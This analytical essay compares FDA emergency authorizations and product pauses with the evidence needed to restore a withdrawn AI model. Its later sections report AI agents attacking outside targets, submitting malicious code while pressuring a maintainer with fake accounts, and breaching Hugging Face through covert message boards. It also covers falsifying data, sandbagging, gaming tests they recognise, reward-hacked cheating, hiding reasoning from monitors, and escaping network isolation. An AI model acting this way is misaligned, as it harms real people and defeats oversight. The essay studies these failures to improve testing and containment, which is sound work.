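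The law accepts weaker evidence in an emergency only where the need is greater, which makes the emergency test harder to pass in one respect. A company seeking ordinary approval usually doesn't have to show that patients lack an alternative. But a product can't get an emergency use authorization (EUA) if an approved alternative exists, unless that alternative is in short supply, some patients can't take it, or the germ may be resistant to it.

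Several safeguards stay in place as far as the emergency allows. Patients must be told that the product has only emergency permission, what is known and unknown about its risks, and that they may refuse it. The manufacturer of an unapproved product must monitor harms and keep records that the FDA can inspect. But in an emergency the FDA may waive prescription requirements, some manufacturing rules and even REMS programs, the kind of restriction that made a dangerous drug, alosetron, acceptable by limiting it to a small group of patients.

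An authorization lasts as long as the emergency declaration behind it, but the FDA can revise or revoke it sooner if the product fails, new harms appear or better treatments arrive. Patients already being treated may continue if their doctor thinks it necessary. The FDA must publish its reasons for granting or revoking an authorization.

Much of the evidence can be collected in advance. The FDA encourages companies to submit data before an emergency begins, and it can authorize a product for a threat that has not yet arrived. The developer of a withdrawn AI model could likewise start collecting evidence before an attack.

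### Hydroxychloroquine began with weak evidence

On March 28, 2020, when Covid-19 had no approved treatment, the FDA authorized two old malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for patients hospitalized with the disease who could not join a clinical trial.

FDA (2020) later described what it had relied on. In laboratory studies, the drugs acted against the virus. A brief report on 100 Chinese patients said that those on chloroquine improved, but did not specify the comparison group. In a French survey of 20 patients, those who took hydroxychloroquine had less virus after six days than a non-randomized comparison group. The agency assumed that less virus would mean better health. It was also reassured by the drugs' long safety record in other diseases.

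Better evidence arrived within weeks. In a randomized trial of 150 patients, hydroxychloroquine did not clear the virus any faster than usual care. RECOVERY, a large British trial, then compared 1,542 hospital patients on the drug with 3,132 who received usual care. In its preliminary results, 25.7% of the patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the plausible range, from a 2% reduction in the risk of death to a 26% increase, left almost no room for a useful benefit. RECOVERY's investigators announced the result on June 5, and the FDA revoked the authorization ten days later.

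The agency's reviewers also found a flaw in the original reasoning. The early papers had compared the total amount of drug in the lungs with the concentration that stopped the virus in a laboratory dish. They should have counted only the drug that was free to act, and the authorized doses would have supplied far too little of that to stop the virus. Doses high enough to work would have been toxic. Those papers were available in March, so a closer review might have caught the problem before any patient received the drug under the EUA.

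The risks were harder to measure. By May 6, the FDA knew of 109 people who had serious heart problems after taking chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19, 25 of whom had died. Most had also taken other medicines that disturb the heart's rhythm, and nobody knew how many people had taken the drugs. Only five of all the reports the agency collected mentioned hydroxychloroquine supplied under the authorization.

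Doctors were supposed to report what happened to each patient they treated under the EUA. By late May, the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million treatment courses, but doctors had reported on only 1,763 patients. Many courses had probably not reached a patient, but the reports were still too few to be of much use, and they had no comparison group. RECOVERY, a trial in another country that did not depend on the US authorization, established whether the treatment worked.

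### Who wanted hydroxychloroquine, and who wanted it back?

President Trump said on March 19, 2020, that the drug could be a "game changer", and two days later he called for its immediate use. In August 2022 the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published emails showing how such enthusiasm reached the FDA. On the morning of the authorization, Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, wrote "We should talk" to the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, when she forwarded him an email from the television doctor Mehmet Oz promoting the drug.

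The emails show that there was pressure, but not that it decided the outcome. Rick Bright ran BARDA, the federal agency that requested the authorization. He later complained that the health department's top lawyer had directed him to make the drugs widely available. According to BioPharma Dive, he said he had worked with Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, on an alternative, an authorization limited to hospitals. Other officials disputed Bright's wider accusations and pointed out that he had signed off on the request, according to a Politico story summarized in KFF Health News' *Ousted Vaccine Official Accuses HHS of Nepotism*. If Bright is right, the authorization was the more cautious of the two options.

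The evidence of pressure is much stronger for the attempt to restore the drug. Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, repeatedly urged Hahn to reverse the revocation. Steven Hatfill, a volunteer who worked for Navarro, drafted a new application and chose the Henry Ford Health System in Detroit to submit it, concealing the White House's role. The application asked for wider use than before, including to prevent infection. Henry Ford had just released a favorable study, which other scientists quickly criticized for errors and bias.

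The FDA refused the application around August 10. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that some of Navarro's pressure had been inappropriate. The written test probably helped Hahn resist it, because Navarro had to argue that the data met a legal standard, which they plainly did not. Doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 on their own judgment, since it had ordinary approval for other diseases.

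The FDA looked less independent two weeks later. Trump had accused it of deliberately stalling on blood plasma from recovered patients, and officials at the National Institutes of Health doubted whether the treatment worked. The FDA authorized plasma on August 23, the day before the Republican convention. Hahn overstated the benefit at a press conference and then apologized.

### Two antibodies came back under a 5% limit

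In February 2021, the FDA authorized a pair of laboratory-made antibodies that attach to the coronavirus, bamlanivimab and etesevimab, for high-risk patients with mild or moderate Covid-19. The agency had much better evidence for the pair than for hydroxychloroquine, including a randomized trial against a placebo. But the virus could mutate so that the antibodies no longer worked. Later that month, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization 094* (2022), the agency required a process for monitoring virus genome databases for new variants.

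The FDA already knew that resistant variants could make an antibody treatment ineffective. It had authorized bamlanivimab on its own in November 2020, then revoked that authorization in April 2021 as resistant variants spread. It still allowed bamlanivimab to be given with etesevimab, because the second antibody worked against some of those variants.

Officials first paused supplies of the pair state by state, and by late May they had done so in eight states where resistant variants exceeded 10% of cases, ABC News (2021) reported. On June 25 they paused supplies nationwide, when the two main resistant variants together made up more than 11% of US cases and their share was rising. In its notice *Pause in Distribution and Utilization of Bamlanivimab/Etesevimab* (2021), the Indian Health Service told doctors to use either of two other antibody treatments that were likely to work, so the pause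 did most patients little harm.

On August 27, the FDA allowed the antibody pair back only in states where resistant variants made up 5% or less of cases. At first 22 states qualified, and by September 2 all of them did. The delta variant had crowded out the resistant ones, and laboratory tests suggested that the unchanged antibodies still worked against delta.

IHS's *Resumption in Use and Distribution of Bamlanivimab/Etesevimab* (2021) explains that the FDA considered the trend, the precision of the estimates and any new variants, as well as the limit. Doctors had to ask where patients had been in the two weeks before infection. Someone who had recently been in a place above the limit, or had close contact with an infected person from one, was not supposed to receive the pair, even if it could be used for local cases.

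The level for resuming supplies was about half the level at which officials had paused them. Whatever the reason for this gap, it was sensible. With a single limit, a state near it could have switched the treatment on and off every few weeks, and if the figures were slightly out of date, patients could have received a drug that had stopped working.

On December 22, 2021, the FDA removed the 5% limit. By January 15, omicron accounted for more than 99% of US cases, and the pair was very unlikely to work against it. On January 24 the agency stopped the pair's use everywhere, under a new rule that excluded regions where infections were likely to come from a resistant variant. The old limit would have required a stop sooner, because omicron must have passed 5% well before it reached 99%. Cavazzoni (2022), writing for the FDA in *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, explained that the pair might return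 to regions where susceptible variants came back, but it never did.

The 5% limit is still the clearest example of a return tied to a measured condition. It depended on a national system that was already tracking variants, and on laboratory tests that could show fairly quickly whether the antibodies still worked. A developer could set a similar limit for an AI model, for example on the share of attacks that get past its safeguards. But the limit would be of little use unless someone kept testing the model against new attacks and measuring the results after it returned.

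### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine returned in ten days with a warning

Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Covid-19 vaccine received an EUA in February 2021, after a trial of about 44,000 people. On April 13, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing it. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed blood clots in the brain along with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, and one had died. These were the known cases from about 6.8 million doses, a rate of less than one per million.

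There were good reasons to stop even at that rate. Doctors might have missed other cases, because nobody had told them to look for this rare combination. They might also have treated it with heparin, the usual drug for clots, which could make the condition worse. The pause drew their attention to both problems quickly. Meanwhile, Americans could get vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna.

The CDC's outside advisers met the next day but decided they needed more information before voting. When they met again on April 23, the count had risen to 15 cases, three of them fatal, after nearly 8 million doses. All 15 patients were women, and 13 were under 50. The rate was about seven per million doses for women under 50 and about one per million for older women.

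The advisers voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccination for all adults. The CDC and FDA lifted the pause that day and added a warning about the clots. The CDC estimated that resuming would prevent at least several hundred deaths over six months and cause a few dozen clotting cases. Some advisers voted no because they wanted stronger advice for younger women, not because they opposed a return.

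Officials brought the vaccine back even though the known rate of clots had roughly doubled during the pause. This was reasonable because they had mainly needed to find out whether six cases were the first sign of hundreds, and ten days of looking made that unlikely. They did not need to know exactly how the vaccine caused the clots, and doctors now knew how to recognize and treat them.

The pause did some damage to public confidence. In a poll soon afterward, fewer than half of US adults said they were confident the vaccine was safe, well below the share who trusted the other two vaccines. The effect of the pause is hard to separate from that of the clots themselves, which would have become public anyway.

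In December 2021, the CDC's advisers voted unanimously to recommend the other vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. By March 2022, the FDA had confirmed 60 cases, or about three per million doses, and nine deaths. In May, it limited the vaccine to adults who could not get or take another, or who would otherwise refuse vaccination. The risk per dose was somewhat higher than the estimate of April 2021, but the bigger change was that the other vaccines were now plentiful, so there was almost no benefit left in keeping this one in general use.

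### Elevidys returned within a week

Elevidys is a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. No emergency was declared, but families made a similar argument against delay, since muscle a boy loses while waiting does not grow back.

The evidence that Elevidys worked was already in dispute. In 2023 the FDA gave it accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market on an indirect sign of benefit. Here the sign was that patients' muscles made a shortened version of a missing protein. A larger trial then failed to show better movement, its main goal. In June 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible for gene therapies, overruled his reviewers and widened the approval to include patients who could no longer walk.

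In March and June 2025, Sarepta, the manufacturer of Elevidys, disclosed that two teenagers who could not walk had died of liver failure after treatment. In June it stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who cannot walk. In July the public learned of a third death. A man had died in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus to carry the gene into the body.

On July 18, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused at first, saying it had seen no new danger in patients who could walk, but on July 21 it agreed to pause them from the end of the next day. The FDA then announced that it was investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. On July 28 it concluded that Elevidys had not caused his death and recommended resuming shipments for patients who could walk, which Sarepta did.

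The pause was voluntary, so the company formally made both decisions, but the FDA had requested the pause and then cleared the way for the company to end it. The finding about the Brazilian boy removed one reason for alarm, and neither of the two patients who died of liver failure had been able to walk. But nobody had yet established why their livers failed, or shown that any new precaution would prevent liver failure in others.

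Patients' families had campaigned for access throughout. Conservative commentators had also attacked Vinay Prasad, who had replaced Marks and had long criticized approvals based on weak evidence. Prasad left the FDA the day after it recommended resuming shipments and returned less than two weeks later. The public record does not establish whether pressure from the families and commentators changed the FDA's decision, but the timing makes it hard to rule out.

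In November 2025, the FDA kept its July distinction between patients who could walk and those who could not, and removed the second group from the approved use. It also added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about liver injury and liver failure. Doctors had to test patients' livers every week for at least three months, and Sarepta had to follow about 200 patients in a new safety study. The boxed warning came more than three months after shipments resumed, whereas Johnson & Johnson's vaccine had its new warning on the day it returned.

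### How the emergencies changed the standard

The emergencies shortened decisions from months or years to days or weeks. This worked best when officials had one narrow question and a system for answering it. During the vaccine pause, they needed to know whether many more people had clots, and doctors across the country could look for cases. For the antibodies, they needed to know which variants were spreading. The Elevidys pause was even shorter, but it ended with the main question about the liver unanswered.

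The amount of evidence also fell, though not equally for each product. The antibodies and the vaccine had already passed randomized trials, so officials needed to check only what had changed, whereas hydroxychloroquine had not passed such trials. Urgency is a better reason to accept a quick check on a tested product than to accept one that nobody has properly tested. This would favor restoring a withdrawn AI model with a narrow fault and a good earlier record over one whose original tests had missed something fundamental.

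Emergencies also change what regulators compare a product with. In March 2020, hydroxychloroquine had no approved alternative. By May 2022, regulators could compare one vaccine with two safer ones. A risk that is acceptable in the first month of an emergency may therefore be unacceptable a year later, even if the product hasn't changed. The same would apply to the harms of restoring an AI model or keeping it off.

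In all of these emergencies, regulators still required that benefits outweigh risks. They also kept warnings to patients, public reasons for their decisions and the power to revoke them. Reporting by doctors was the weakest safeguard, at least for hydroxychloroquine, where it was required but mostly didn't happen.

A standard is easier to defend if it is public before anyone applies for permission. In September 2020, the FDA wanted makers of Covid-19 vaccines to follow half of their trial participants for at least two months after the last dose. The agency had lowered its ordinary standard, and this was the minimum it would accept. The two-month wait would push any authorization past the presidential election. According to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, the White House held up the FDA's guidance for weeks. On October 6, the FDA published the two-month standard in a set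 of briefing papers without asking for approval, and the White House cleared the formal guidance later that day.

### Do emergency permissions become permanent?

Critics of emergency powers often warn that temporary permissions never end. For the three Covid-19 products, they did:

| Product | Authorized | Use stopped or narrowed | Authorization revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | March 28, 2020 | June 15, 2020 | June 15, 2020 |
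| Bamlanivimab and etesevimab | February 9, 2021 | Paused June 25, 2021; stopped again January 24, 2022 | December 14, 2023 |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | February 27, 2021 | Paused April 13, 2021; restricted May 5, 2022 | June 1, 2023 |

The dates also partly support the critics. The antibody pair kept its authorization for almost two years after the FDA had stopped its use everywhere. The FDA revoked the authorization (*Revocation of EUA 094*, 2023) only after Eli Lilly, the manufacturer, reported that every lot had expired and asked the agency to end it. REGEN-COV, another antibody treatment, which omicron had made ineffective by January 2022, kept its authorization until December 2024, when the FDA revoked it at its maker's request. These authorizations did little harm because nobody could use them, but they could have become active again if the virus had changed.

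The federal public health emergency for Covid-19 ended in May 2023, but the separate declarations that supported emergency use authorizations stayed in force. An authorization that lasts "for the duration of the emergency" can therefore continue after most people would say the emergency is over.

By the end, each of the three products had failed, become useless or lost out to something better, so none was a hard case. Elevidys is a more worrying precedent, although it never had an EUA. The FDA approved it early, based on an indirect sign of benefit, and then widened its use after a disappointing trial. By the time patients died, many families were counting on it. An AI model restored for an emergency could gain similarly committed users within weeks. The model would also have no shelf life, so permission to use it would need its own end date.

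## What evidence shows that a repaired model is safe enough?

US officials could restore the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after ten days because they had one main question to answer. A developer that wants to restore an AI model has to support four separate claims, and each needs its own kind of test:

1. The original failure no longer happens. Regression tests check this by rerunning the situations that produced it.
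2. Close variants of the failure don't happen either. This takes fresh red-teaming by people or AI systems that had no part in the repair.
3. The repair has not caused a new failure. Testers have to repeat the broad evaluation that came before the first release.
4. If the failure recurs, someone will catch it in time. Monitoring drills stage a failure and check whether the alarms go off and staff respond.

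A developer can have good evidence for one of these claims and very little for the others. GPT-6 Astra is an example, although it was a new model and not a repaired one. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test based on that incident, and Astra never attacked the targets planted in it. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes results from a test with similar temptations, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond the challenge and attacked outside targets, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project.

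### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The result is a 95% upper bound, which means that if the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

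| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound. Twenty trials without a failure are compatible with both a perfect repair and a model that fails one time in eight.

How much a clean replay proves also depends on how often the model failed before the repair. In July 2026, AISI tested models on a hacking challenge with open internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counted ten such runs out of 122 across all the models tested, so the other models did this in only one of 79 runs.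 In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

If a developer repaired Mythos 5 and reran the challenge 20 times without any unauthorized action, that would be good evidence, because the unrepaired model would have less than a 1% chance of doing the same. But the worst attack happened in only one of the 43 runs. If that is roughly its true rate, the unrepaired model would have about a 62% chance of completing 20 runs without repeating it. A developer should therefore run the old version alongside the new one to check that the test can still produce the failure.

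Small tests can also miss a fault entirely. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 runs. Apollo had run the older GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 times on the same task, which was enough to reveal the problem because that model falsified data in 36 runs. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

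### Reading the figures published for Fable 5 and the long-running model

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's new classifier blocks one technique in over 99% of cases. It did not publish how many attempts the figure is based on. A tester needs about 300 attempts if none get through, or about 475 if one does, to show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than 1%.

If 1% of attempts did get through and each was independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would probably succeed at least once:

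*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

The calculation shows that blocking 99% of attempts is different from stopping 99% of attackers, but it is not a forecast for Fable 5, because by Anthropic's account a "success" might yield nothing useful to an attacker. Real attempts also aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks a prompt once will probably block it again, and a long series of blocked requests may get the account suspended.

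The replay that OpenAI ran before restoring its long-running model tested the new monitoring. It supports the claim that staff would catch a recurrence. It does not show that the failure had stopped, because the replay still contained unauthorized actions and OpenAI did not specify whether the retrained model had taken them.

OpenAI gave no counts, but even if it had replayed 20 situations and the safeguards had caught everything, the upper bound on their miss rate would have been 14%. The replay test was a reasonable basis for restoring limited internal use under supervision, which is all OpenAI did, but it would be a poor basis for a general release.

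### Attackers adapt, and repairs fit their tests

The formulas treat each trial as a random draw, but attackers don't choose their prompts at random. They study what the model refused, change their approach and share whatever works. Once someone finds a reliable jailbreak, the model's failure rate for everyone who has it can jump from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

Two prompt injection results for Astra illustrate the gap between average and determined attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's automated tests. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 curated attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time. The tests differ in other ways, but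 attacks selected for difficulty are probably closer to what a serious attacker would use.

A repair can also fit its test too closely. Anthropic trained its classifier on the behavior in Amazon's report and then announced how well it blocked that technique. This is a proper regression test, but we would expect the classifier to do well on it. De Havilland's test of the Comet's cabin was falsely reassuring in a similar way, because an earlier test had strengthened the metal.

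OpenAI took some useful precautions against this with Astra. Half the prompts in its standard jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create training data. It also built some of its alignment tests only after training had finished. In one, a model doing office work runs into a warning or an access barrier. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Astra did much better on a test it could not have learned during training, but 19% is still a high failure rate, even though most of the situations were low-stakes.

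Monitors can also look better than they are when they are tested on an incident they were improved to catch. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that OpenAI's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But during the investigation, OpenAI had improved its monitoring specifically for the kinds of behavior seen in that incident. The result shows that the monitor can detect the July break-in, but testing whether it can detect a new one would require staging a different attack.

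### Has the repair caused a new problem?

Overall scores can hide a new fault. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue, in simulation, the same 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to its models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. A developer who checked only the total could have missed this increase, which matters because the models used credentials to get into Hugging Face.

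If testers re-evaluate a repaired model with 100 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look worse by chance even if nothing has changed. A developer under pressure to restore the model could dismiss a real decline as one of those five. Setting the thresholds before seeing the results and rerunning any failed test both make this harder.

Testers also need to evaluate the whole system that users will get. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure in the Hugging Face test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. Results from the model alone would exaggerate the danger to ordinary ChatGPT users, but they would still be relevant to anyone who runs it without those protections, as OpenAI's testers did in July.

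Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes tying each piece of evidence to the exact configuration that produced it and giving it an expiry date. If the developer changes the model's tools or permissions, only the evidence that depends on them lapses. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has tested whether this leads to better decisions. The method would at least prevent a developer from using tests of one product to justify restoring another.

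### What if the model recognizes the test?

These calculations apply only if a model behaves in tests as it would in use. In OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work. In Apollo's tests, which were less like ordinary work, the figure was 41% or 51%, depending on the model's reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

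A model can behave better when it recognizes a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI replayed the July attack in simulation with several models. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did much better than its predecessors, but the researchers suspected this was partly because it noticed that it might be in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, with better training as the rival explanation. The AISI team left Astra out of these comparisons because it recognized the simulation too often.

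A model can also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. During the real attack in July, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behavior in a simulation just because the model knew it wasn't real, since a model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation.

OpenAI tried to correct for test awareness by removing every coding task in which either model had mentioned it. On the remaining tasks, Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, but the correction misses any awareness that a model doesn't mention. Anthropic's alignment researchers warn that a model's failure to mention test awareness is far from enough to rule it out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among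 its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Test failures are therefore more informative than passes. A pass is more convincing when the test is harder to distinguish from real work, and testers can measure how hard it is. OpenAI showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model chose the simulated session 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time, so this one was fairly realistic.

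A related problem is that a model can deliberately underperform on tests. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on an evaluation without being noticed, Astra could do so even with monitors designed to detect it. OpenAI did not report Astra doing this unprompted. But if a developer claims to have removed a dangerous skill from a model, testers need some assurance that the model is trying when it fails to show that skill.

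*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The reviewers, who work at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gave as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of their safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so fuller access might have changed their view in either direction. An argument based on limited capability would do little to support restoring a model that was withdrawn for being too capable.

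### Would anyone catch a recurrence?

OpenAI's system card describes a test similar to a monitoring drill. Researchers gave Astra an ordinary coding job in a copy of the company's systems and also told it to carry out a secret act of sabotage, such as disabling monitoring. They then checked whether various monitors noticed.

The results depended on what the monitor could see and what counted as catching the sabotage. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading a monitor that saw only the model's written reasoning. A specialized monitor that also saw the model's actions, and was allowed many false alarms, caught nearly all the sabotage. But the system OpenAI uses sometimes failed to give the sabotage top priority, the level that pages the security team. Staff might read a lower-priority alert too late to prevent much damage.

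Written reasoning has been one of the best ways to supervise these models, but it is becoming less dependable. OpenAI measured how well models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of similar length, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer. OpenAI has not seen it hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may be limited to tasks the model can do without much thought.

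This also weakens some of the favorable evidence about Astra. OpenAI's monitor checked the simulated coding tasks by reading the model's reasoning, and Astra tends to write less reasoning and include less incriminating material in it. Some of the drop from 73 serious flags to 34 could therefore be due to misbehavior becoming harder to detect. The improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests that scored only its actions, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

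A drill should include the staff as well as the software. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled the resulting security incident in early July did not know how significant the agent's behavior in May was. Even if the automated part of the system had worked perfectly, the break-in might still have followed.

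### Can investigators find the cause?

Engineers could trace the 737 MAX crashes to a sensor and a few rules in a program. A language model's behavior comes from billions of weights acting together, so there are no comparable rules to inspect. Investigators can still look for what in the situation triggered the unsafe behavior and what in training made the model prone to it.

Järviniemi and colleagues made progress in finding what triggered the attack. Mythos 5 had been working from a summary of its earlier steps, a standard way of handling long tasks. The researchers cut the record off just before the attack, edited the summary and let the model continue in a simulation. If the model had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional, evidence that the maintainer was real should have prevented the attack.

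After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 would usually say when asked that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Confusion about what was real therefore can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers suspected "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reached for whatever conclusion would let it continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, even though human programmers commonly use such files.

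Teaching Mythos 5 to give better answers about who might get hurt would help it do better in an interview, but might not change what it does. The researchers suggested that its safety training might carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not test this without details of how Anthropic had trained it.

OpenAI had that kind of information about its own models but drew only cautious conclusions. During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, complex cheating became more common and earned rewards. OpenAI wrote that this "may have contributed" to the later behavior. It also believes that the agents' secret communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together. Both explanations are plausible, but confirming them would require retraining a model without the suspected cause and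 checking whether the behavior disappears. This is expensive for a large model, though testing a smaller one might provide a partial answer.

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal calculations, may eventually provide more direct evidence of safety. Researchers can already find some internal patterns associated with particular ideas and alter them to see what changes. In principle, this could help distinguish a model that takes its target for a simulation from one that only writes that it does. OpenAI is investigating whether monitors could read such signals as its models' written reasoning becomes less informative. For now, it would be unwise to restore a model solely because someone has found and removed a suspicious pattern, since the same tendency may be represented in other ways.

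Stopping the search for a cause too early can also do harm. The agents had been using an internal software store as a message board and a route to the internet. When it broke down on July 4, OpenAI's security team closed one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store. This dealt with the routes the agents had used, but not their tendency to look for routes. The cybersecurity tests then resumed. By July 8, agents had found new ways to leave messages and get online, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

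### What containment would mean for software

If investigators can't establish the cause, the remaining option is to limit the damage from another failure, as Boeing did with the 787's batteries. AISI (2026) similarly concluded from its own incident that test environments must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

For an AI model, containment means limits that other software enforces and the model cannot override. Srivastava gives the example of a refund system in which a separate check rejects any payment above a set amount. Other limits could include running the model on computers with no internet access, giving it passwords that expire quickly, capping its actions per hour, and letting it make only changes that staff can reverse.

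A capable model may look for the weakest point in its containment, unlike the heat and gas that the battery's enclosure had to withstand. OpenAI's test environments had no internet access, but models could download software from an internal store that could reach the internet, and that one permitted connection was enough to defeat the isolation. OpenAI has since isolated its networks more strictly and now uses its own models to attack the barriers continuously. Testing a barrier only against weaker models would not provide good evidence for restoring a stronger one.

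Containment also works much better for some faults than for others. It can limit what a misaligned model does with its own access, but if a user tricks a model into explaining how to break into a power company, the harm happens on the user's computer, where the developer has no control. The closest equivalent to containment in that case is to restrict who can use the model.

### What a few quiet weeks prove

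Limited, monitored use produces evidence that no test can, because the tasks are real. OpenAI found its long-running model's faults during such use, after its standard tests had missed them, and concluded that no fixed set of tests could anticipate everything. Because few people had access, the company could pause the model before the problems got worse.

This works well for common faults and poorly for rare disasters. By July 20, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the "several weeks" since it restored the long-running model. The same rule applies to time as to trials, provided the amount of use stays the same. After four weeks without a serious incident, the 95% upper bound is three every four weeks, or 39 a year. Lowering the bound to one a year would take about three years without a serious incident. A model that causes a disaster once a year on average has a 93% chance of causing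 none in any given four weeks.

Counting sessions is more informative than counting weeks, because access can expand quickly. Ten thousand sessions without a serious failure give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of serious failures. If the developer then opened the model to the public and it handled a million sessions a day, that bound would allow up to 300 serious failures a day.

It also matters whether anyone would have noticed a failure. If monitoring catches a fraction *d* of serious failures, the bound after *n* uses with none detected becomes roughly:

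*3 / (n × d)*

Monitoring that catches half of incidents doubles the bound. In practice, *d* can be low for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test records for break-ins and found three. In August it learned that the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth break-in from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity. The later search was far more convincing, but for seven months the lack of reports had given no sign that the January break-in had been missed.

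Developers can learn faster by also tracking smaller failures, which happen often enough to measure. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which is for misbehavior that forms part of a broader plan. This puts the upper bound on each model's rate of such misbehavior at about 1 in 18,000 tasks, assuming the monitor would have recognized it. Minor flags appeared in 13.6% of Astra's tasks, so a change in that rate would show up within days. A fall in minor failures is only indirect evidence about disasters, because the two may have different causes. A rise soon after a model's return would still be a good reason to pause it again.

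Evidence from a small group of users may also not apply to a larger one. The cyber defenders who regained access to Mythos 5 in June had no wish to break its safeguards, so months of trouble-free use by them would be a poor guide to what would happen if anyone could sign up. Each time a developer admits a new kind of user or gives the model a new tool, it has to gather some of the evidence again.

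## When does keeping a model off do more harm than restoring it?

Tests and monitoring leave some risk that a restored model will cause a disaster. Leaving the model off can also do harm, especially during a wave of cyberattacks. For each level of access, the two can be compared week by week:

*net benefit = (harm the model averts − harm a substitute would avert) − (added chance of disaster × cost of disaster)*

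Harm that a substitute, such as an older model, could prevent does not justify the risk of restoring the withdrawn model. Similarly, the US rule on emergency use of unapproved medicines requires that no adequate alternative exists. The "added chance" of disaster excludes the risk that attackers will cause one with other tools.

### An invented emergency

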